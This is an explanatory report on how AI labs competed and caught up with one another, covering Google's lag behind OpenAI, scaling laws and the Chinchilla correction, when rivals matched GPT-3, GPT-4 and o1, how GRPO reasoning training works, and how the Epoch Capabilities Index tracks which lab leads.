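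Google may have held back to protect its income from search advertising, but this explanation is the hardest to test because a company protecting search would probably cite safety too. Google's use of BERT is more informative. In October 2019 it began using the model in its search engine to interpret about one in ten English-language queries in the United States, so it clearly had no objection to transformers that made search better. Its existing business may have influenced which kind of transformer it valued, much as Polaroid's film business influenced what the company wanted from a digital camera.

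That would also help to explain why Google bet on models like BERT. A search engine mainly has to understand queries and pages, which BERT did better than GPT, and the test scores of 2018 to 2020 gave Google good reason to continue. But Google also worked on other kinds of models. It had a decoder-only transformer before OpenAI did, and it built the chatbot Meena. The main difference was that OpenAI kept enlarging one kind of model, while Google spread its effort over many.

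The spread was partly due to how Google was organised. Until 2023 its parent company, Alphabet, had two large AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which trained separate language models. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of compute. A week later Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and had trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, the same compute would have been better spent on a model about a quarter of the size, trained on nearly four times as much text. A single laboratory would presumably have had that result before starting such an expensive run. The divisions did not always stop people from working together, since the team that developed the transformer came from both Google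 Brain and Google Research.

The explanations fit different periods. Because Google published the transformer, OpenAI could start from the same point in 2017. Google's scattered effort and its preference for models that interpret text over models that generate it best explain OpenAI's progress up to GPT-3. Caution mattered most between 2020 and 2022, when Google had chatbots but did not release them. Google had the relevant skills first, so the transformer is a poor example of a shift that defeats an incumbent by making its expertise obsolete.

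### Google's recovery

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that combining the talent in one team, backed by Google's computing resources, would significantly speed up progress. The first Gemini models followed in December. In March 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro topped LMArena, a ranking based on which of two models' answers users prefer. Later that year Stratechery wrote that Google, unlike Amazon, had both its own AI chips and a model competitive with the best to run on them.

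Google's recovery was uneven. It planned to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro in June 2026 but missed the date (9to5Google, *What Google has teased about Gemini 4*, 2026) and later cancelled the model (The News International, *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). Also in June, it lost Shazeer to OpenAI and, two days later, the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Meanwhile, it had begun what it called its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4.

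Gemini 4 brought Google back to the front within weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several evaluations into one Intelligence Index. On 30 September, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 points on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 above Google's previous large model, which was more than seven months old (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Only selected users had access until Google opened the model to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). On 28 October its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place with 59 points (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), although it still trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in coding, where Google had long been weak.

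Google had lost first place three weeks later, when it released a slightly better model, Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked the new model third with a score of 61, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

For Google, the episode looks more like a delay than a reset. Two years passed between GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's arrival at the top of LMArena, and throughout that time Google kept the chips, money and research staff it needed to catch up. Shazeer, a celebrated researcher who had led pretraining for Gemini, left in June 2026. Google still took first place in October, though some of his pretraining work may have gone into the new models.

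The change in the industry has lasted longer. In 2017, Google and DeepMind had built three of the five designs that the transformer was measured against. In November 2026, the two developers ahead of Google were OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Google has returned to the frontier but now shares it with companies that built their position on its invention. A poorer incumbent might not have recovered, since few companies could fall two years behind and still spend billions of dollars to bring back one researcher and part of a start-up's team.

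## How long rivals took to match large-scale language models

GPT-3 used much the same public design as its predecessors, but its size made it hard to match. Few developers could afford a model that large, and in early 2020 few believed the size was worth the money, though OpenAI had evidence that it was.

### How progress became a budget decision

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported what happened when they trained transformers of many sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell along a smooth curve known as a power law:

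L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant that depends on the text and how the model splits it into tokens. Under this law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. A 20% cut takes about 87 times as much compute, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the number of parameters and the amount of text, and found that the depth and width of the network hardly mattered.

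A developer could therefore estimate what a larger training run would achieve before paying for it. GPT-3 was the first big test. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys such measurements and lists a scaling exponent of 0.048 at that scale, close to the original. By the time of GPT-4, the forecasts were precise. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and also predicted its results on part of a programming test.

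But a model with lower loss is not necessarily more useful. OpenAI found that some abilities remained hard to predict, including performance on one task where larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. In 2020 a developer could accept the scaling law and still doubt that a lower loss would be worth millions of dollars.

### The Chinchilla correction

The 2020 paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make its model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. Rivals copied the approach, including DeepMind, whose Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and also trained on 300 billion tokens.

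The advice was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. One of their three methods fitted this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. Enlarging the model reduces only the second term, so a developer who keeps doing only that is eventually limited by a shortage of text.

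DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier error partly on the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The 2020 experiments had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the 2020 result and attributed the disagreement instead to how researchers counted operations, how gradually they raised the learning rate at the start, and how they tuned the training algorithm.

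Rivals copied an expensive mistake in OpenAI's published recipe, and one of them later published the correction. After that, matching GPT-3 took only about a third as much compute. Many developers now deliberately train well past Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Who matched GPT-3, and when

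The most detailed study of the models that followed GPT-3 is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022 after examining nine models and consulting about 30 experts. Cottier called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text, used all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. His stricter standard for a replication required the same architecture as GPT-3 and a score within 2% of GPT-3's on the same tests.

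The table lists the main followers. OpenAI published GPT-3 at the end of May 2020.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Announced or published | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | Unknown | May 2021 | Uncertain |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs (Israel) | About June 2021 | August 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | Unknown | October 2021 | Probably better |
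| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | Unknown | October 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | Better |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | Unknown | December 2021 | Probably similar, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | About November 2021 | April 2022 | Much better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | Unknown | May 2022 | About 2% worse |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (China) | Unknown | August 2022 | Probably better |

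The measured delay between GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher depends heavily on which dates are compared. Cottier's headline figure of seven months runs from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. DeepMind then waited a year to publish, so the public saw a gap of a year and a half. Cottier also estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, which puts the gap between the two finished models at 11 months or more. The seven-month figure overstates how fast DeepMind reacted to GPT-3, because DeepMind had already begun scaling up language models in late 2019. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, recalled that GPT-3 gave the existing project "an organizational push".

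Gopher matched GPT-3 by any reasonable standard. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) reported in *Scaling Language Models* that it beat the best earlier language models, including GPT-3, on 100 of 124 tasks. It scored 60.0% on MMLU, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%, though it improved much less in mathematics and logic. PaLM matched GPT-3 even more clearly. OPT-175B only just qualifies, with average accuracy about 2% below GPT-3's on 14 tests, but Meta was the first developer to set out to replicate GPT-3 and succeed, which took 23 months.

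The compute threshold is a poor substitute for such comparisons. Google's LaMDA passed it in 2021 but probably performed worse than GPT-3, and Cottier gave HyperCLOVA an even chance of being as good as GPT-3.

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build a model like GPT-3. Cottier concludes that they had not realized how useful such a model would be or how predictable the benefits of scale were. GPT-3 showed them both, and publicity about its abilities sped up the developers that followed more than anything else did. If OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws, Cottier guesses that another developer would have found one or the other about six months later, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

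### What it cost to follow

Most other developers were short of money. Cottier ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and engineering expertise as the next.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

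These estimates are rough, and GPT-3's final training run could plausibly have cost anywhere from $5 million to $33 million. The cost fell about sevenfold in two years, mainly because Meta used newer Nvidia chips that could be up to six times as efficient. Free software for training across thousands of chips also helped. Even so, compute for a typical project of this kind cost about 16 times as much as salaries.

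Expertise could partly make up for a smaller compute budget. Cottier estimates that in 2022 a team with $2 million for compute could have replicated GPT-3 only if it had the skills and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, a team could have afforded more failures and succeeded with about four people who had two years' relevant experience between them.

At a workshop in October 2020, one participant compared work on the scale of GPT-3 to experiments at large particle accelerators, which need many people with different expertise (*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021)). Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from a company with more than $10 million in capital and a focus on machine learning, or from a partnership that included one. Tsinghua built GLM-130B with compute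 that Zhipu AI paid for. Hugging Face, an AI company, led BigScience, an open collaboration that built BLOOM with a French state grant of computing time worth about $3.4 million. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective using donated chips, tried to replicate GPT-3 without a sponsor on that scale, but the 20-billion-parameter model it finished did not perform as well as GPT-3.

### Matching GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training settings but kept GPT-4's secret. The GPT-4 report omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI did disclose that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release in March 2023. The company therefore already had a much stronger model when the public first tried ChatGPT in November 2022.

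MMLU is the most convenient test for dating when rivals caught up, because most developers reported scores using the same format, with five example questions in the prompt. The table uses scores in that format, taken from the developers' own tests.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Months after GPT-4's release | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 0 | 86.4% |
| Gemini Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 9 | 83.7% |
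| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 2024 | 12 | 86.8% |
| Llama 3 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 16 | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 21 | 87.1% |

The date when Google matched GPT-4 is debatable. *Gemini* (2023) reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, but Ultra worked through each question many times to get that result. Beebom's *Anthropic Announces Claude 3 AI Models; Beats GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra* (2024) gave its lower score on the usual form of the test. On a hard set of mathematics problems, Ultra solved 32% and GPT-4 solved 30%. Google had therefore nearly matched GPT-4 by December 2023, but it did not release Ultra to the public until February 2024. The smaller Gemini Pro, which it released first, was closer to GPT-3.5. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent evaluation, found that Pro scored 65.2% on MMLU, compared with 67.8%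 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.5% for GPT-4 Turbo.

The last of those scores is almost six points below what OpenAI reported for the original GPT-4. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 85.1% for yet another version. Scores can therefore differ more between versions and testing methods than between developers in the table, so a match on this test alone is only approximate.

The evidence that Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 is broader. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 50.4% to GPT-4's 35.7%, according to InfoQ (2024). The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (2024) that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release. But Anthropic acknowledged that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo using optimised prompts. By March 2024, Anthropic had clearly caught up with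 the original GPT-4 from a year earlier, but less clearly with OpenAI's latest version.

The lag between finished models was probably longer than 12 months. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in August 2022, and Anthropic can't have finished Claude 3 before August 2023, because its training data ran to that month. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 19 months after OpenAI finished GPT-4, so the lag was between 12 and 19 months.

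Chinese developers took longer. In September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4's release, Alibaba reported a score of 86.1% for Qwen2.5-72B. This was just short of GPT-4's score but would count as a match under Cottier's 2% allowance. DeepSeek passed GPT-4's score three months later.

OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 did not obviously slow its closest rivals. The first comparable models appeared 12 to 15 months after GPT-3, whose method OpenAI had published, and 9 to 12 months after GPT-4, whose method it kept secret. Secrecy may still have delayed them, because ChatGPT's success had by then given rivals far more money and a stronger reason to hurry.

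### How Anthropic got in

In 2021, after OpenAI had published GPT-3, a group of its former employees founded Anthropic, partly because they wanted to give more weight to safety as models grew. They included four of the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei. Brown was also first author on the GPT-3 paper. Cottier ranks a lack of such expertise as the second-largest obstacle, but Anthropic had this expertise from the start.

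Anthropic also raised enough money to overcome the largest obstacle, the cost of training. Its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, about two and a half times Cottier's estimate of OpenAI's total compute spending on GPT-3. It raised another $580 million in 2022. But costs were rising, and Altman said GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest up to $6 billion in Anthropic between them.

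Anthropic matched GPT-4 about three years after its founding. This is good evidence that scaling did not protect incumbents from a well-funded entrant. It is weaker evidence that outsiders could catch up, because Anthropic's founders had helped create the method at the leading laboratory.

### The "no moat" memo

In May 2023, seven weeks after GPT-4's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google employee under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". Two months earlier, someone had leaked the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model. Within weeks, hobbyists had it running on laptops and were adapting it for as little as $100. They used a technique called LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The memo cited a comparison in which GPT-4 rated one adapted model with 13 billion parameters at 92% of ChatGPT's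 quality. The memo concluded that free models would soon be as good as Google's and OpenAI's.

Free models reached those levels, but more slowly than the memo implied. In December 2023 the French start-up Mistral released Mixtral, which anyone could download. In the outside test of Gemini, which also covered Mixtral, it scored 68.8% on MMLU, a point above GPT-3.5 Turbo. But Mixtral scored 60.8% on harder reasoning tasks, compared with GPT-3.5 Turbo's 71.0%, and completed 1.4% of web-browsing tasks, compared with 8.9%. A model can do well on a knowledge test, or impress a judge with its answers, and still be much weaker at difficult work. Meta's Llama 3 405B, also free to download, took 16 months to match GPT-4.

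The memo was right that Google and OpenAI could not keep rivals from learning how to build such models, but it wrongly treated the cost of adapting a model as the cost of competing. Hobbyists could adapt LLaMA for $100 because Meta had already paid to train it. Training Llama 3 405B took about 120 times as much compute as training GPT-3, and the free models that matched GPT-4 came from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

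Companies that give their models away can stop doing so. Epoch AI notes that Meta reportedly discussed abandoning its largest open model, Llama 4 Behemoth, in favour of a closed one. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that open models were still following the frontier at a roughly constant lag, while the gap in training compute had grown.

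## How reasoning models were matched within months

DeepSeek took 21 months to match GPT-4 but only about four to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and on 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which scored about as well as the finished o1. DeepSeek also published its method, while OpenAI kept most of its own secret.

### How the training works

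Reasoning training starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose answers a computer can check. In the version that DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step has four parts:

1. The developer draws a batch of questions, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks that come with tests.
2. The model writes several complete solutions to each question. Its choice of words is partly random, so the solutions differ.
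3. A program checks each final answer and assigns a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

The program checks only the answer, not the reasoning that led to it. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for laying out its response in a set format. At each step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 steps.

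DeepSeek's algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It scores each solution against the others written for the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Aᵢ is the advantage of solution i, rᵢ is its reward, G is the number of solutions in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model's four solutions end in 408, 418, 398 and 406. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the first solution considerably more likely and the other three somewhat less likely.

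If two of the four solutions had been right, the advantages would have been +1 for the right ones and −1 for the wrong ones, so a correct solution counts for more when it is rare. If all four had been wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean, so the model would have learned nothing from the question.

The older PPO algorithm judges solutions with a second neural network, usually about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation. GRPO also limits how far one batch can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy. Researchers still use GRPO. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, describes it with the same rewards of 1 and 0.

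DeepSeek first applied GRPO to its V3 base model without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students. Its solutions grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own work, using words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To produce R1, DeepSeek returned to the base model, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and then put it through further rounds of reinforcement learning and ordinary training.

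### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published with o1-preview, described the method in general terms and reported the results. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem. Accuracy rose smoothly with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On the AIME, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and the full version of o1, then unreleased, scored 74.4%.

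OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, how it rewarded the model or how much compute it used. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. The full model came out on 5 December with OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), which describes the training in equally general terms.

The hidden reasoning text would have been useful to rivals, because a model can learn to reason by imitating good examples, but R1-Zero showed that they did not need it. They did need to know that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the effort, and OpenAI had announced that on the first day.

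### Who matched o1, and when

The table gives the scores developers reported for their own models on the AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science test. All scores are for a single attempt at each question.

| Model | Developer | Released | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 52.5% | 58.5% |
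| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Grok 3 (Think) | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 83.9% | 80.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 61.3% | 78.2% |

(The o1 scores are for a version dated 17 December, and Google's are for an update released on 21 January.)

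Within eleven weeks of o1-preview's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba had models that beat it in mathematics but were far behind it in science. Google came close to the full o1 in both subjects in January. In February, xAI passed the full o1 in both, and Anthropic passed it in science but not in mathematics.

R1's lead over o1 on the AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam, was less than a tenth of a question. o1 scored higher on six of the 11 measures for which DeepSeek reported both models' results. Its largest lead was on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where it scored 47.0% to R1's 30.1%. *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, an essay written soon after the release, cites early users who thought R1 slightly worse than o1 overall. R1 therefore nearly matched o1, more closely in mathematics and competitive programming than in general knowledge.

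R1 lagged o1 by at least four months, plus however long OpenAI had held the model before announcing it. The full o1 came out only 46 days before R1, but OpenAI already had a version scoring 74.4% on the AIME in September.

Release dates can also make a rival look slower than it was. An Epoch AI essay repeats hearsay, which it describes as believable, that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. There is no public confirmation of this. In January 2025, a month before Anthropic released a reasoning model, Amodei wrote that it was among the companies that had found such training effective.

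Anthropic may have waited because reasoning models are expensive to run. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as much text when it uses extended thinking. A company short of chips might reasonably have delayed offering it.

### How much the method was worth

Epoch AI also estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training, meaning how many times more pretraining compute a model without it would need to score as well. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, used the curve to estimate the compute such a model would need to match o1, and divided that by GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was about ninefold. If GPT-4o took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a non-reasoning model would have needed about 3.6 × 10²⁶ to match o1 on that test.

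Results for other tests and for Anthropic's models ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100, with a central estimate of about 10. For Claude, the training and the longer thinking time contributed about equally, so each would account for roughly a factor of three if the total was 10.

These estimates are rough because they rely on few models and on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Most of the tests also have answers that are easy to check, and the method works best on such tests. Reasoning models were no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined.

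Even so, a tenfold gain is about as large as the compute gap between the richest laboratories and many of their followers. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute of the models that Epoch AI studied. A developer with the method could temporarily compete with one that had ten times the compute but had not yet adopted it. Once both used it, the richer developer would regain its advantage.

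R1 is a different case, because OpenAI already had the method. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Epoch AI calls its o1 figure speculative, because it had to assume that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added little compute. If the figures are right, DeepSeek got similar results with about a tenth of the compute, but most of the saving came from pretraining V3 efficiently. Reasoning training was a small part of both totals.

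### Why matching was fast

Developers could match reasoning models quickly because they had already done the hardest part, which was training a strong base model. GRPO provides no training signal when every sampled solution to a question is wrong, so the base model has to succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 solutions has only a 15% chance of containing a correct one. At 15.6%, R1-Zero's starting accuracy on the AIME, the chance is 93%. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* concludes that most of the difficulty was in having a base model as good as V3. Several developers had one by late 2024 because they had spent the previous year and a half catching up with GPT-4.

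The added training was also cheap. DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, about 5% of what V3's training run cost. That figure excludes salaries and much of the experimentation, though DeepSeek tried the method on a smaller model first. Epoch AI had estimated $1 million, but it assumed 65,536 solutions in each step, and DeepSeek later disclosed that it had used 512. A failed attempt would hardly have mattered at DeepSeek's reported price, whereas one at GPT-3 in 2020 could have cost millions.

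OpenAI had also removed much of the uncertainty. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher quoted in *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, argued that o1 helped its imitators most by showing that the approach was extremely effective, after which companies formed teams to reproduce it. Knowing which ideas to avoid, such as searching through a tree of possible solutions, also helped. Altman made a similar point: "it is (relatively) easy to copy something that you know works".

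Nobody else had done it sooner, even though rumours about OpenAI's project had circulated under the names "Q*" and "Strawberry", and DeepSeek had published GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) seven months before o1-preview. In that paper the algorithm improved a specialised mathematics model, but nobody outside OpenAI had shown how far such training could go. Google had been in a similar position before GPT-3.

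DeepSeek was further along than most. While building V3, it trained the model partly on the output of an early version of R1, which it had made from an older base model. It was therefore already working on reasoning before it released V3 in December, and its 2024 papers suggest that it had been moving in that direction before o1. Its four months were partly a replication of OpenAI's work and partly the end of its own project. (OpenAI suspected it of training on o1's outputs, but later replications suggest that its method works without them.)

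Meta had a strong base model, Llama 3 405B, and far more chips than DeepSeek, but in January 2025 it still had no reasoning model. The Information reported that some Meta leaders feared the next Llama would be worse than DeepSeek's model. Llama 3 405B was good enough to build a reasoning model on. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes how Nvidia turned a slimmed-down version of it into Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1 and o1. The reinforcement learning used less than 1% as much compute as Llama's pretraining, although Nvidia had first trained the model on solutions written by R1. An incumbent can therefore have what a new method requires and still adopt it late, as Google did with chatbots.

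### How much of a lead OpenAI kept

By the time DeepSeek matched o1 with R1, OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3. The announcement came on 20 December 2024, 15 days after the full o1 came out and a month before R1. *Scaling inference* gives o3's announced scores as 88% on GPQA and 2727 on Codeforces, a rating scale for competitive programmers. R1 scored 2029 on Codeforces and 71.5% on GPQA, four points behind o1 and more than 16 behind o3.

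That comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, because anyone could download its model, while OpenAI had only announced o3. OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025, and the released version scored 83% on GPQA. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already scored 84% in March, and an updated R1 reached 81% at the end of May. Google therefore came within a few points of o3's original score about three months after the announcement, and DeepSeek came within seven points after about five months. OpenAI stayed ahead of DeepSeek by improving its models, but it did not pull away from Google.

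OpenAI's lead in know-how had lasted much longer. It had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, so it may have had the essential idea a year or more before anyone else acted on it. That lead survived rumours, but the release of o1-preview ended it within months. A laboratory that used a new method internally for longer before releasing anything might delay its rivals further, but it would forgo the revenue from an earlier release.

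### What happened when the training became expensive

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and trained it with ten times as much compute, a figure that almost certainly covers only the reasoning stage. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that if the compute used for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs by about 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute overall, which was growing about fourfold a year.

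Followers would have to spend far more to match reasoning models if developers scaled reinforcement learning up to the level of pretraining. A run of 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the largest at the time, would cost about $200 million at the prices DeepSeek paid, nearly 700 times what it spent turning V3 into R1. At the early-2025 pace of growth, developers would reach that scale in 8 to 14 months. xAI got there sooner. It reported in July 2025 that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining.

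Such spending favours rich laboratories only if it keeps buying better models. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's results to compare giving a reasoning model more reinforcement learning with letting it think for longer. To match the gain from 100 times as much thinking, a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. By the same ratio, the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and o3 improved the model about as much as letting it think three times as long. Ord argues that increases on this scale were possible only because developers had started from almost nothing, and that such increases would soon become impractical.

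If Ord is right, spending on reinforcement learning alone would not have put the leaders far ahead. But most further gains would then come from longer thinking, which uses chips every time someone asks a question. Rich laboratories have an advantage there too, both in how much thinking they can afford to offer and in how good their models are.

Followers can use less compute for training by learning from other models' solutions. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning got good scores with less than 10²⁰ operations of reinforcement learning, a tiny fraction of its pretraining compute, after learning from solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. However, this requires someone else to have trained a stronger model already. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that laboratories with little compute would probably still have to build their own training problems and run large-scale reinforcement learning to train models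 that reason well across many kinds of task. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for the training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time.

The rising cost had not yet clearly separated rich developers from poor ones. Epoch AI judged that Chinese developers, most of which have much less compute than the American leaders, had not fallen far behind in capability. It found this hard to interpret, partly because reasoning gives such a large boost and laboratories had adopted it at different times. It expected the gap in compute to widen as American companies finished data centres costing tens of billions of dollars each.

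Several laboratories could match o1 because their base models were nearly as good as OpenAI's. OpenAI's pretraining appears to have sped up in early 2026, so a follower trying to repeat what DeepSeek did would now have to match a better base model as well as a far larger reinforcement-learning run.

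## How large leads have been and how often they changed hands

Since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models. First place has changed hands at least eleven times, usually by margins smaller than the measurement error. Chinese developers have been about seven months behind.

### How the index combines many tests

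No single test can track the lead for long, because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, as Epoch AI notes. The index avoids this by placing old and new tests on one scale. It uses item response theory, a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability, C, and each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

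A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A test's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

Two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models link those tests. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope together, using only the scores, then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index uses 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The *Overview* also discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models are on the index, funded the underlying paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and that Google DeepMind researchers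 collaborated on it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

The pace of progress shows how much time a lead in points represents. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the recent pace, one point represents about 26 days of progress, and a six-month lag amounts to a capability gap of 7 points, up from 3 at the older pace.

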